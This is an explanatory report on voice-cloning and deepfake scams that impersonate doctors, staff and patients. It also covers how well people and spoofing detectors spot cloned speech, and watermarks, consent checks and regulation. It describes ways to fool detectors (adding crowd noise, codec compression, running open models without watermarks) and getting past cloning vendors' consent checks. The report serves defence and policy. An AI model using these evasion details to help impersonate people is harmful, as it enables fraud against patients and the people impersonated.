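Divya Perumal is an Auckland eye surgeon who specialises in glaucoma and cataracts. In early May 2026, a member of the public told her about a Facebook video in which she seemed to be selling an eye medicine of her own invention. The video advertised the medicine as a cure for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia, and showed her calling the medical industry "a cartel", according to NZ Optics' *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*. It looked like a news interview. NBR's *Deepfake eye scam a public safety risk* reports that the interviewer, NBR editor Mike McRoberts, was also faked. mivision's *Deepfake Scam Hits NZ Ophthalmologist* (2026) quotes Perumal as saying "There was a clone, a video of my voice".

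Perumal suspects the makers used her practice's YouTube channel, which has 117 educational videos. A few seconds of her speech would have been enough to clone her voice. She told NZ Optics that there had been no hack and that no patient data was at risk.

The video ran mainly as a paid advertisement that did not appear on Perumal's own pages or in public searches, so she could not easily find it. She suspects it targeted elderly New Zealanders with eye disease. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) reports that she couldn't complete a complaint to Meta, Facebook's owner, because the form required a web address and the advertisement didn't have one. Perumal described the experience in the magazine *New Zealand Doctor* on 29 July, under the headline "Medical deepfakes target the vulnerable and degrade trust".

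She has called the advertisement a public safety risk, which is a fair description because glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually without pain. A patient who gives up prescribed eye drops for a fake cure may notice nothing until they have permanently lost some of their sight.

Dr Murphy, a New Zealand doctor whose likeness appeared in many fake videos, said people had told her they had stopped taking their diabetes medication and sent money for alternative products because they thought she recommended the products. Health NZ, the country's public health service, published her account as a warning and added that these scams tend to impersonate doctors who also do research.

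A fake lecture by Sir Jim Mann, another New Zealand diabetes specialist, was posted on Facebook in November 2024. According to RNZ's *Diabetes doctor caught in deepfake deception* (2025), an imitation of his voice told patients to stop taking metformin, a standard diabetes drug, and buy gummies instead. Helyer Donaldson's *Fears deepfake adverts for medicines putting people at risk* reports that the president of the national diabetes society knew of at least three doctors whose names and images scammers had used, and thought several patients had bought the products.

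In Australia, a fake interview with the endocrinologist Jonathan Shaw also attacked metformin. Patients reached the interview through an advertisement promising easy, cheap treatment (Whitehead, 2025, *Deepfake technology exploited a well known endocrinologist's trust and authority*). Shaw's institute received dozens of calls about it, according to SmarterArticles. The same article reports that Beth Holland, an American woman with a painful condition called lipedema, paid $300 for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor. Her credit card company refunded the money.

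In August 2026 the university hospital in Ghent, UZ Gent, warned the public about AI-generated videos in which medical professionals seemed to recommend supplements and medicines. One of the professionals shown was Professor Piet Hoebeke, who went to the police. Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026), based on a report by the news agency Belga, calls this the third major incident in Belgium in six months. The earlier ones involved Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of the university hospital in Leuven. A deepfake of Meyfroidt had advertised a homeopathic slimming product.

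Scammers were already faking well-known television doctors in Britain and France by 2024. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, the AI expert Henry Ajder said such videos "really took off" that year. Hilary Jones, a British doctor and one of the victims, complained in the same report that videos taken down one day were back the next under a different name.

### How much of the deception is the voice?

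Most of these fakes are videos that combine the voice with a familiar face, a doctor's name and perhaps a television studio. News reports rarely explain how the makers produced the sound. Newsmonkey, for example, mentions the misuse of Hoebeke's image but doesn't say whether anyone cloned his voice.

A fake video can deceive people without closely copying the voice. Joel Bervell, an American doctor known for correcting medical myths online, found a video that looked like him but didn't sound like him, according to SmarterArticles. His regular followers might have noticed, but a stranger would have had no reason to. In another case, the software made the voice less like the doctor's. An account took dozens of videos from her page to sell hair products and used AI to make her accent American, according to Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice to hawk* (2026).

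Some of the doctors don't exist. "Dr Anna Kowalska" promoted weight-loss products on Facebook as a New Zealand doctor, but RNZ's *Fake New Zealand doctors are trying to sell you GLP-1 weight loss* (2025) found no registered doctor of that name. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, traced a "gynaecologist" claiming 13 years' experience to a video app's library of ready-made characters.

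Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, distinguish between impersonating a real doctor and inventing one. A fake of a real doctor exploits that doctor's reputation, whereas the makers of an invented doctor have to create the appearance of expertise from scratch. Only impersonation requires a clone of a particular person's voice, and only then is there an impersonated doctor who can complain that the fake is false.

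It isn't clear how much more persuasive a cloned voice makes these advertisements. In one experiment on cancer prevention that Baydili and colleagues review, people who saw a deepfake video were more misinformed afterwards than people who read the same kind of false claim as text. But the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. The video also combined a face and a voice, so the result doesn't show the effect of the voice alone. Another study used clones of doctors' voices to educate patients, without deceiving them.

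No one knows how common the fakes are. Baydili and colleagues caution that a *BMJ* article and Athni's *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (2026) document the problem but don't measure its prevalence. They also found very little evidence connecting medical deepfakes with lasting changes in behaviour or with clinical harm. Dr Murphy's account shows that some people stopped their medication, which is serious, but nobody can work out a rate from it.

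The available counts could overstate or understate the problem. ESET found more than 20 TikTok and Instagram accounts using fake doctors, but it sells security software and counted only the accounts its staff came across. One campaign can also produce many videos. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* reports that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found eight videos of the same former health official, Duncan Selbie.

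Many victims may never come forward. Santosh Bugwandin, a South African urologist, learned that an advertisement showed him launching a new drug and asked buyers for their bank details. According to Medical Brief, he told reporters that the police did not want to open a case without an actual crime, and that people may not want to discuss a sexual health product with the police.

### Staff impersonated to their own hospital

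In April 2024 the US health department's cybersecurity centre warned hospitals about criminals who rang IT help desks and pretended to be employees, usually in finance. The callers already had personal details that helped them pass identity checks. Once they had access to the employee's accounts, they redirected insurers' payments to bank accounts they controlled. The centre warned that attackers might also try AI voice impersonation, but did not attribute these calls to it.

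A cloned voice would probably have been little help to the callers. They succeeded because they had the right personal details, and help desk staff who don't know an employee wouldn't recognise the employee's voice. Cloning is more useful when the target knows the impersonated person well, such as an assistant who speaks to the same manager every day.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee warned its employees about deepfake video calls in *Deepfake video phishing* (2025). A message that seems to come from a colleague or supervisor leads to what looks like a video call, in which the supposed boss urgently asks for a password or a payment. The warning doesn't name any hospital that has fallen for this scam.

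The American Hospital Association urged health systems to be vigilant about deepfakes as early as September 2023, according to Axios' *Deepfakes could supercharge health care's misinformation problem* (2023). The association's representative compared the threat to ransomware, which he said hospitals had been too slow to deal with. *Deepfakes Expose Gaps in Healthcare Security* points out that a fabricated voice, unlike ransomware, contains no malicious code for a hospital's usual security software to find.

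Fraudsters could also target medical decisions. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a conceptual paper, compares deepfakes aimed at clinicians with ordinary medical mistakes. In an ordinary mistake, a clinician misreads genuine evidence, which training can make less likely. With a deepfake, the evidence is fabricated, so a competent clinician can reason correctly from it and still harm a patient. As a hypothetical example, a fraudster could use a consultant's cloned voice to telephone a ward and change a prescription.

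### Patients impersonated to insurers and clinics

Some organisations use speaker verification to identify callers, and a cloned voice could be used to get past it. In March 2023 the journalist Nick Evershed reported in *Guardian Australia* that he had got into his own account at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, using a clone of his voice and his customer number. This was a test, not a fraud, and Centrelink does not provide medical care, but it shows that even the cloning software of the time could produce a voice that a telephone system in real use accepted.

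The best clones score about as high on voice similarity as a second real recording of the same person, so a system that checks only similarity has little basis for rejecting them. But those scores come from clean laboratory audio, and a company can add a spoofing detector (software that classifies speech as real or synthetic), so they don't measure how often an attack on an insurer would succeed.

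A caller usually needs identifying details as well as a voice. Evershed needed his customer number, and a clinic might ask for a date of birth or an address. Where staff identify patients only by such details, a fraudster who has them can often impersonate a patient without a clone, as the help desk callers did. A clone is more useful if the receptionist knows the patient, or if the fraudster needs to sound like someone of a different age or sex.

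Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) lists insurance fraud and data theft among the possible uses of deepfakes that impersonate doctors rather than patients. A fake doctor might, for instance, vouch for treatment that never took place.

Some people with ALS speak through a device that uses a clone of their own voice, so a synthetic voice on the phone isn't proof of fraud. A clinic that hung up on every synthetic voice would turn away patients who have no other way to telephone.

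### Relatives and friends in invented emergencies

A 67-year-old man in Kolkata got a call from someone who sounded exactly like Ajoy, an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in a private hospital and urgently needed money. In less than an hour, the man transferred 95,990 rupees, or about $1,000. He then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called him. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026), a newspaper column, retells the case, which Indian media reported in August.

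The cloned voice was the acquaintance's, not the supposedly ill relative's. The hospital story explained the urgency and perhaps why the relative could not speak. The fraud did not require a real hospital or patient, so a health service could do little to notice or prevent it.

Seth treats the call as AI voice cloning but doesn't explain how anyone established this. The imitation was good enough for the victim to recognize the voice, but a good mimic might have managed that without software, particularly over a telephone and with a frightened listener. Many such cases will stay uncertain unless investigators recover a recording or the equipment.

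Official figures have the same problem. India recorded 2.815 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025, with losses of 224.95 billion rupees, or about 80,000 rupees per complaint. The Kolkata man lost about a fifth more than that average. The totals cover every kind of online fraud and don't separate false medical emergencies from other stories. Seth notes that the government publishes no separate national figure for voice cloning.

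Surveys that seem to fill that gap need careful reading. In 2023 the security company McAfee asked about 7,000 adults in seven countries about AI voice scams. Its widely quoted figure of one in four combines the 10% who said they had experienced one with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew. If a person who receives one suspicious call tells 20 friends, all 21 can truthfully report that call. The respondents also could not reliably tell whether a voice was synthetic, and McAfee sells products meant to protect people from such scams.

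Doctors' own families may be targets too. The Texas Medical Association's *New AMA Guidelines Counter AI Deepfakes Impersonating Physicians* mentions deepfakes of physicians as a way to scam their relatives. Shryock (2026), in *AI is impersonating doctors*, also refers to scam calls that use synthetic voices to impersonate doctors. Unlike the Kolkata report, neither source gives details such as who received the call and how much they lost.

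### What a research dataset adds

For most doctors in the public eye, a research dataset adds almost nothing to the risk. Perumal already appeared in her practice's educational videos on YouTube. The fake videos of David Taylor-Robinson, a British professor of public health, used footage from a 2017 conference and a parliamentary hearing, according to eWeek. Scammers can take such material from the internet in minutes, so they have no reason to apply to an access committee for recordings of consultations. A dataset could add more risk for a doctor who has never appeared online, because a published consultation might be the only public recording of their voice.

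Patients are more exposed, since many have never put their voices online. But a recording labelled only with a code number is of little use for impersonation, because the attacker doesn't know whose voice it is or whom to call. The added risk therefore depends on how the attacker could identify the speaker.

An attacker might match a recording in the dataset to a named video of the same person, as in the Mayo Clinic experiments. The attacker could already have cloned the voice from the video, but the dataset adds the diagnosis. This could make a fraud much more convincing, because someone selling a false cure for ALS would know who has the disease, and a caller inventing an emergency would know which illness to mention.

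If the attacker identifies the patient some other way, for example because the patient says their name in the recording or was the only participant at a particular hospital, the dataset may supply both the voice and the diagnosis. An estranged partner who knew that the patient had joined the study might also recognise the voice without any software. Such a person wants that patient's voice in particular, so the ease of copying doctors' voices from YouTube does not protect the patient.

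A patient's illness may make their voice harder to impersonate. Cloning models tend to make dysarthric speakers sound healthier, so a daughter who talks to her father every day might notice that he suddenly speaks too clearly, though an insurer's call centre probably wouldn't. Researchers want better clones of impaired speech for training speech recognisers, but these would also make this kind of impersonation easier.

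Scammers can also misuse a patient's voice without knowing the patient's name. They could clone the voice of an unnamed speaker whose speech is slurred by Parkinson's disease and use it to praise a bogus treatment, since the slurring would make the testimonial more believable. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which language models wrote false patient testimonials on request, but they caution that this doesn't show how common audio or video versions are. Friends who recognised the voice might believe that the speaker had recommended the product.

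Publishing only clones would not prevent any of this if they sound like the patients, because a clone can serve as the reference clip for another clone.

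## Can people or software tell a cloned voice from a real one?

People who hear one short clip do only a little better than guessing when they judge whether a voice is real or a modern clone. The best software is almost always right on clean recordings but misses more fakes on telephone calls, and an outdated detector can flag nearly every real speaker as fake. When fakes are rare, most of the voices that even a good detector flags can be real, and some may belong to patients whose illness has changed their speech.

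### What listeners can hear

A listener may have to judge whose voice is in a recording, or whether the voice is real. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested both judgments, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 people. First, 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When the clips paired a real voice with its clone, they said "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said so only 11% of the time, so listeners weren't just giving that answer to every pair.

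Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They knew that some of the clips were synthetic, while most patients who answer the phone aren't expecting a synthetic voice.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that fifty British listeners labelled 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real voices as human, which was not a significant difference. Designed voices were easier to spot. A second group labelled only 41% of them as human, but labelled 81% of the real voices as human after hearing the same real recordings as the first group. People therefore judge a voice partly by what else they have just heard. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the recordings, which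 may have made the real voices harder to recognise.

The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game with 1,768 players. Players heard one clip at a time, and the fakes came from 138 speech generators. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%.

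Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust real speech more but are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. The second half is doubtful, because if players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes than in 2021, and they caught slightly fewer. Some of the real clips also came from newer collections, including one of podcasts and political speeches, so a change in the recordings may explain part of the drop. If the loss of trust is real, a patient who doubts a genuine call from a nurse may hang up.

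Practice helps a little. Players learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, then levelled off.

### Why one call is harder than a pair of clips

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) used an easier test in *Beyond the Benchmark*. Three listeners heard a real recording from a meeting and a clone saying the same words, and chose the one they thought was real. They chose the Qwen3-TTS clone in 27.0% of pairs when the model was given a clip and its transcript, and in 35.6% when it was given only a speaker embedding. If they had been unable to tell the clones from real speech, they would have chosen the clones about 50% of the time. They chose clones from an older model, F5-TTS, only 1% of the time.

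A pair is easier because the listener only has to decide which clip sounds more real. With a single clip, they must compare it with their own idea of how real speech sounds. A standard statistical model of such judgements, which assumes that the listener doesn't favour either answer, gives the relationship:

accuracy on single clips = Φ(Φ⁻¹(accuracy on pairs) ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Baroudi and colleagues' listeners were right in 73.0% and 64.4% of pairs. The formula converts these figures to about 67% and 60% for single clips, close to what Barrington and colleagues measured, so the studies disagree less than they appear to from their reported percentages.

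All three listeners said they had relied partly on background sounds, such as other people talking, that only the real recordings contained. They also noticed that the cloned speech had a steadier pace. A fraudster can add background noise, and someone who answers a call has no real recording to compare it with.

People are also less alert in ordinary life than in an experiment. According to *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners who are not paying attention to whether a voice is real do little better than chance, so laboratory tests overestimate what people would notice.

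Partial hearing loss may not make people much worse at detecting faked sound. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hard-of-hearing people detected 90.0% of videos with faked sound, compared with 90.3% for hearing people and 41.2% for d/Deaf participants. These scores don't apply directly to telephone calls, because a viewer may notice that the sound doesn't fit the picture.

### How a detector learns, and why it fails

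Developers train a spoofing detector on recordings labelled as real or synthetic. The software measures features of each recording, such as the strength of each frequency over time, and a classifier combines them into a score. Training adjusts the classifier until synthetic speech usually scores higher than real speech. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any recording that scores above it.

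A detector can use any difference between real and fake recordings, including irrelevant ones. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) reports that in two standard datasets, the real recordings began and ended with longer silences than the fakes, so a detector could do well by measuring silence. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026) describes another shortcut. If some voices occur mainly among the real examples and others mainly among the fakes, the detector partly learns who is speaking. The paper also reports that a detector with an error rate below 1% on one dataset can make twenty times as many errors on another.

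Even a detector that avoids such shortcuts may fail on a new generator. According to King, most detectors rely on faint traces of the process that produces the sound wave, and different generators leave different traces. Some detectors also do worse on a familiar generator after small changes to its settings.

Software that detects cloned voices in one collection of recordings can fail on recordings from elsewhere. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) trained a simple detector on about 10,800 recordings. When they tested it on other recordings from the same collection, 98% of those it flagged were clones. They then tested it on 12 real and 12 fake recordings from the internet, and it flagged 11 of the fakes but also 11 of the real ones.

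Processing a recording can also make detectors less accurate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector's error rate rose from 0.34% to 7.97% after heavy compression with ordinary audio formats. It rose to 21.10% after compression with one neural codec, which turns speech into tokens and back. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) reports that detectors also often flag real speech that has only been restored to clean up the recording.

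Baroudi and colleagues tested an older detector, AASIST, exactly as its developers had released it. It had learned from a 2019 dataset of studio-quality speech and older fakes. They tried it on both kinds of Qwen3-TTS clone in four types of speech, which makes eight tests:

| Type of speech | Real recordings flagged | Clones flagged (clip and transcript) | Clones flagged (embedding only) |
|---|---|---|---|
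| Audiobooks | 19% | 39% | 6% |
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% |
| Acted emotional dialogue | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Air traffic control radio | 99% | 92% | 87% |

AASIST flagged clones more often than real speech in only one test, which used audiobook speech cloned from a clip and transcript. It flagged 99% of the genuine radio recordings, probably because noisy radio sound with a narrow frequency range is unlike the real speech in its training data. Changing the threshold would not help, because the scores for real and cloned speech overlap too much.

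AASIST also did poorly on the clones that listeners spotted most easily. It caught only 36% of the meeting clones made by F5-TTS, which had fooled the listeners least, but 89% of those made by another model, XTTS-v2. A clinic therefore can't assume that software will catch the clones its staff miss.

### How good are the best detectors?

Newer commercial detectors do much better. The evaluation company Podonos publicly ranks detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half real and half made by about 25 recent speech generators. In the ranking of 29 October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems were more than 95% accurate. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, by the company's own researchers Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), reports that its two systems led the ranking with three errors each, an accuracy of 99.93%. AASIST was 48.17% accurate, no better than guessing.

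Some commercial products did far worse. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of the real speech as fake. A buyer therefore needs to see both error rates for the product they are considering.

Detecting cloned voices in this test is also easier than detecting them on a hospital's telephone line. The clips last less than five seconds on average, and the real recordings, which make up half the test, come from three public collections of clear speech, which developers may already have used for training. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* notes that the test covers only English and will need updating as new voice generators appear. Podonos has made telephone-quality versions of all the clips but had not published results for them by the October ranking.

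The best evidence on telephone calls comes from a Microsoft study, *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), in which 80 people acted out genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, using cloning tools of their choice. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real speech, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A fraudster with cheap equipment may therefore be harder to catch.

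Including telephone recordings of fakes in the training data mattered more than using a larger model. The results are from September 2025, before Qwen3-TTS appeared, so they may overstate how well the system would detect current clones. Müller and Choong's own detector was 94.5% accurate overall but caught only 83.7% of the fakes from models that, like Qwen3-TTS, predict audio tokens one at a time.

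Noise can also hide a clone from a detector. Univaso and San Segundo ran a cloned sentence through Hive's detector, which rated it 100% likely to be fake. After they added loud babble, the sound of many people talking, the rating fell to zero. Severe distortion from an overloaded microphone had the same effect. They tested only one man's voice, but a call from a crowded waiting room could contain this kind of noise.

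### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 calls, of which 10 use a cloned voice to deceive staff. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real callers:

- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The detector raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are right. A caller who sets off an alarm therefore has less than a 2% chance of being a fraudster, even though the detector catches nearly all the fakes. The false-alarm rate matters most here because almost all the callers are real.

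The same calculation with error rates from the tests above shows how much a lower false-alarm rate helps:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real callers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Delgado and colleagues, fakes played through a loudspeaker | 7.6 | 100 | 7% |
| Neural Defend, clean recordings | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The last row assumes that a detector could score as well on patients' telephone speech as on clean clips, which nobody has yet shown.

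A clinic can also make a larger share of its alarms correct by checking only high-risk calls. Suppose it runs the first detector only on 200 requests to change bank details, 5 of which are fraudulent. It would expect about 14 alarms, and 4 or 5 of them, nearly a third, would be correct. Even then, staff should treat an alarm as a reason to check the caller's identity another way, not to refuse the request.

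### False alarms on impaired speech

A detector that mistakes one patient's voice for a fake may do so every time that patient calls, whereas the example assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among callers. Staff who believe the alarm could refuse the patient a prescription or appointment they need. A patient with dysarthria may also find it especially hard to dispute the alarm over the telephone.

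*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors using 21,855 real clips of people who stutter. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged stuttering speech as fake more often than fluent speech. All six were trained on fakes made in 2019 or earlier, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current products.

Which speech impairments mislead a detector probably depends on what it measures. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) warns that its intonation-based detector could mistake people with monotonous voices or speech disorders for synthetic speakers. A detector based on pauses might be less likely to flag some patients. *Investigation of Deepfake Voice Detection Using Speech Pause Patterns* (Kulangareth, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) found that clones pause less often than real people, so a patient who often stops for breath might seem especially human. But the study excluded anyone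 with a speech disorder, so it can't confirm this. Even among healthy speakers, its detector wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real recordings.

*HCFD* by Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026) tests detection on patients' speech, including the TORGO recordings. They passed each recording through several neural codecs and counted the results as fakes. A version of the AASIST detector trained on standard codec fakes was 36.71% accurate on dysarthric English and 34.19% accurate on English speakers in an Alzheimer's dataset. A detector they designed and trained for patients' speech reached 96.57% and 96.73%, on speakers who were not in its training data.

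So training on impaired speech can help a great deal, but accuracy combines missed fakes with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many real patients the detector would flag. The "fakes" are also recordings of patients that were compressed and restored, not clones saying something new. King expects neural codecs to become more common in internet calls. If a clinic's telephone service adopted one, a detector trained this way might flag every real patient.

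Age is another concern, since many patients are old. *SCDF* (2025) found that detectors were more likely to miss fakes of older people's voices. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found no sign that its detector's false alarms on real speakers varied by age, gender, ethnicity or first language, and the detector's few mistakes involved poor recordings. This is compatible with the *SCDF* result, which concerns missed fakes.

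Some people with ALS speak through a clone of their own voice, and Dange and colleagues' tongue cancer patients might do the same. A more accurate detector doesn't help these patients, because it detects how the sound was made, not who chose the words. If 20 of the clinic's 10,000 calls came from such patients, a perfect detector would flag all 20 along with the 10 fraudulent calls, so two thirds of its alarms would concern genuine patients.

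### Watermarks

A watermark is an inaudible signal added to synthetic speech to make it easier to recognise. In a typical system, one neural network hides a string of bits (ones and zeros) in small changes to the sound, and a second network reads them back. Developers train the two together, and they compress, filter or add noise to the marked audio during training so that the second network learns to read the bits after such changes. King describes one such system, WavMark.

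Software can detect a known watermark code more reliably than unknown flaws in cloned speech. If speech without a watermark produces random bits, it will match a 16-bit code by chance once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts on average. A stutter or a hoarse voice shouldn't make a match much more likely, because the software doesn't measure how natural the speech sounds.

Watermarks generally survive mild changes, such as moderate compression, better than deliberate attempts to remove them. A watermark trained to survive known removal methods may not survive a new one. King considers watermarking mature but says it is hard to know how many speech products use it.

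The larger gap is that speech has a watermark only if the software that made it added one. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete the watermarking step or choose a model without one, even if the law requires watermarks. A watermark is therefore good evidence that speech is synthetic, but its absence is almost no evidence that a caller is real.

Watermarks are more useful when the person making the speech wants others to recognise it as synthetic. A laboratory that publishes synthetic consultations could mark every file. King warns that synthetic speech on the internet will get into the collections that developers use as examples of real speech, and so make future detectors worse. Developers could use the watermark to find the laboratory's files and leave them out.

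## Which rules and safeguards limit impersonation?

Rules and safeguards can limit impersonation at four points: when someone makes a clone, labels it, or distributes it, and when a listener decides whether to act on what they hear. Measures at the last point are the most dependable. Calling back on a known number, for example, works equally well however convincing the clone is. The earlier measures mainly restrain people and companies willing to follow rules.

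| Point | Main measures | Who must comply | Who enforces them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Consent checks in cloning products | The product's users | The company that sells it | Open models on a user's own computer |
| Labelling | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Suppliers of AI systems, and organisations that use them to make deepfakes | Mostly national authorities | Fraudsters ignore the rules, and a phone call carries no file label |
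| Distributing | Laws on robocalls, impersonation and likeness | Callers, advertisers and publishers | US agencies, states, and people who sue | Fraudsters whom nobody can identify |
| Acting | Callbacks and second factors | Staff who receive requests | The hospital or insurer | Extra work, and little evidence from real use |

### Consent checks in cloning products

Alania-2 is a Turkish speech system that the company PatientDesk AI built for telephone assistants and long narration. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of cloning a voice with the system, which have very different consent checks.

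An instant clone needs a clip of 3 to 30 seconds. The user states that the speaker has agreed, and the company stores that statement with the voice, but nobody checks whether it is true.

A professional clone needs one to five minutes of speech, which the company uses to fine-tune the model for that voice. The result is closer to the speaker, with an average similarity score of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for an instant clone. To get one, the speaker has to pass a live check:

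1. The website shows a random Turkish sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, which expires after 15 minutes.
2. The speaker reads it aloud in the browser.
3. A speech recogniser checks that the words are right.
4. Speaker verification software checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings.

The random sentence makes it hard to pass the check with an old recording, because the speaker has probably never said it. The company tested the voice match on 13 people. At the company's chosen threshold, the software wrongly accepted 0.45% of 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people, or about 11 pairs. The paper also reports that the software rejects 0.5% of genuine readings, based on 84 pairs of recordings from the same person. One rejection among 84 would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a simple count. Thirteen people are too few to show how the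 check would treat relatives with similar voices.

A good clone might pass the voice match too. Alania-2 therefore will not generate any sentence that a speaker has yet to read live, but someone could still use other software.

Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that instant clones have no live check, that the company does not yet watermark its audio, and that it has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. They plan to add watermarks and to extend live verification to instant clones. Extending live verification matters most for impersonation, because a fraudster with only a few seconds of a doctor's speech would choose an instant clone.

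### Tests of other companies' checks

The US organisation Consumer Reports tested six cloning products by trying to copy an employee's voice from publicly available audio. It easily succeeded with four of them, according to Brookman's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a particular phrase.

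The two stronger checks also had weaknesses. NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got around Resemble AI's check and that only Descript's was somewhat effective.

When Gavoille cloned his voice for the French teaching trial, ElevenLabs did check that it was his own. The company may have tightened its rules since the test in early 2025, or it may apply different checks to different kinds of clone, as PatientDesk AI does.

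Consumer Reports also found that four of the companies required only a name, an email address or both to make clones. It recommends collecting credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. It also recommends blocking clones of celebrities and politicians, but this would do little for an eye surgeon whom only her patients recognise. A third recommendation is that software refuse phrases common in scams. This could stop a call about an invented emergency, but a false instruction to stop taking metformin contains no obvious scam phrase.

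These checks are largely company policy. Consumer Reports argues in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse* that products with minimal safeguards may break existing US consumer protection law. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) made a similar argument in July, when it asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Speechify. It alleges that Speechify relies on little more than a tick box to verify consent. The regulators would still have to decide whether the company broke the law.

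Even a ruling against Speechify would not affect someone who clones voices at home with an open model. Better vendor checks would still be worthwhile, because they would stop careless users and the least skilled fraudsters and leave records of the others.

### Labelling synthetic speech

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, who supply AI systems, to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. It also requires deployers, who use the systems, to tell people when audio is a deepfake, which includes speech that falsely seems to come from a real person.

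The main duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking, so it now applies to both old and new systems. The last deadline is 2 February 2027, when watermark detection must work across different systems, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

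A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, explains how to comply with Article 50. It generally asks providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Morais Leitão's *European Commission Confirms the Code of Practice as an Appropriate Instrument* reports that the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, so companies can rely on it to show compliance. This should help, because several national authorities will interpret Article 50 and may not agree, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* points out.

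The EU rules can also apply to a company outside the EU if it offers its system to users there, as Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes for British firms.

Alania-2 shows why one layer of marking may not be enough. The system labels every response as AI-generated in its headers, the lines of text a server sends with the audio. Another program can read this label, but someone who hears the audio over the telephone can't. The label can also disappear when a user saves the audio as an ordinary file.

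Open models are a more serious problem. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover Article 50, so a developer who gives a system away must still ensure that its output is marked. But this duty applies to AI systems, not models, as Paul Weiss notes. A company that builds a cloning app around a downloaded model has to mark the app's output. If a fraudster runs the same model with a few lines of code, there may be no company to add the mark.

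The act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their output. A laboratory that builds its own cloning model for a dysarthria study can probably rely on this exemption. A laboratory that uses a general product such as ElevenLabs or Qwen3-TTS has a weaker claim, because these products were not developed solely for research. The simplest solution is to label published clones as synthetic in either case, which takes almost no effort.

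China has gone further on labels that people can see or hear. Since September 2025, its rules have required services that generate synthetic audio to add a spoken notice or sound signal, as well as a label in the file's metadata. India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic audio and video, and large platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic. Listeners can hear an audible label over the telephone, where metadata is lost, but a fraudster can cut the label out of the recording.

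### US rules on calls and impersonation

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the US law on robocalls. The law therefore restricts the use of cloned voices in such calls, but allows it in an emergency or if the person called has agreed in advance.

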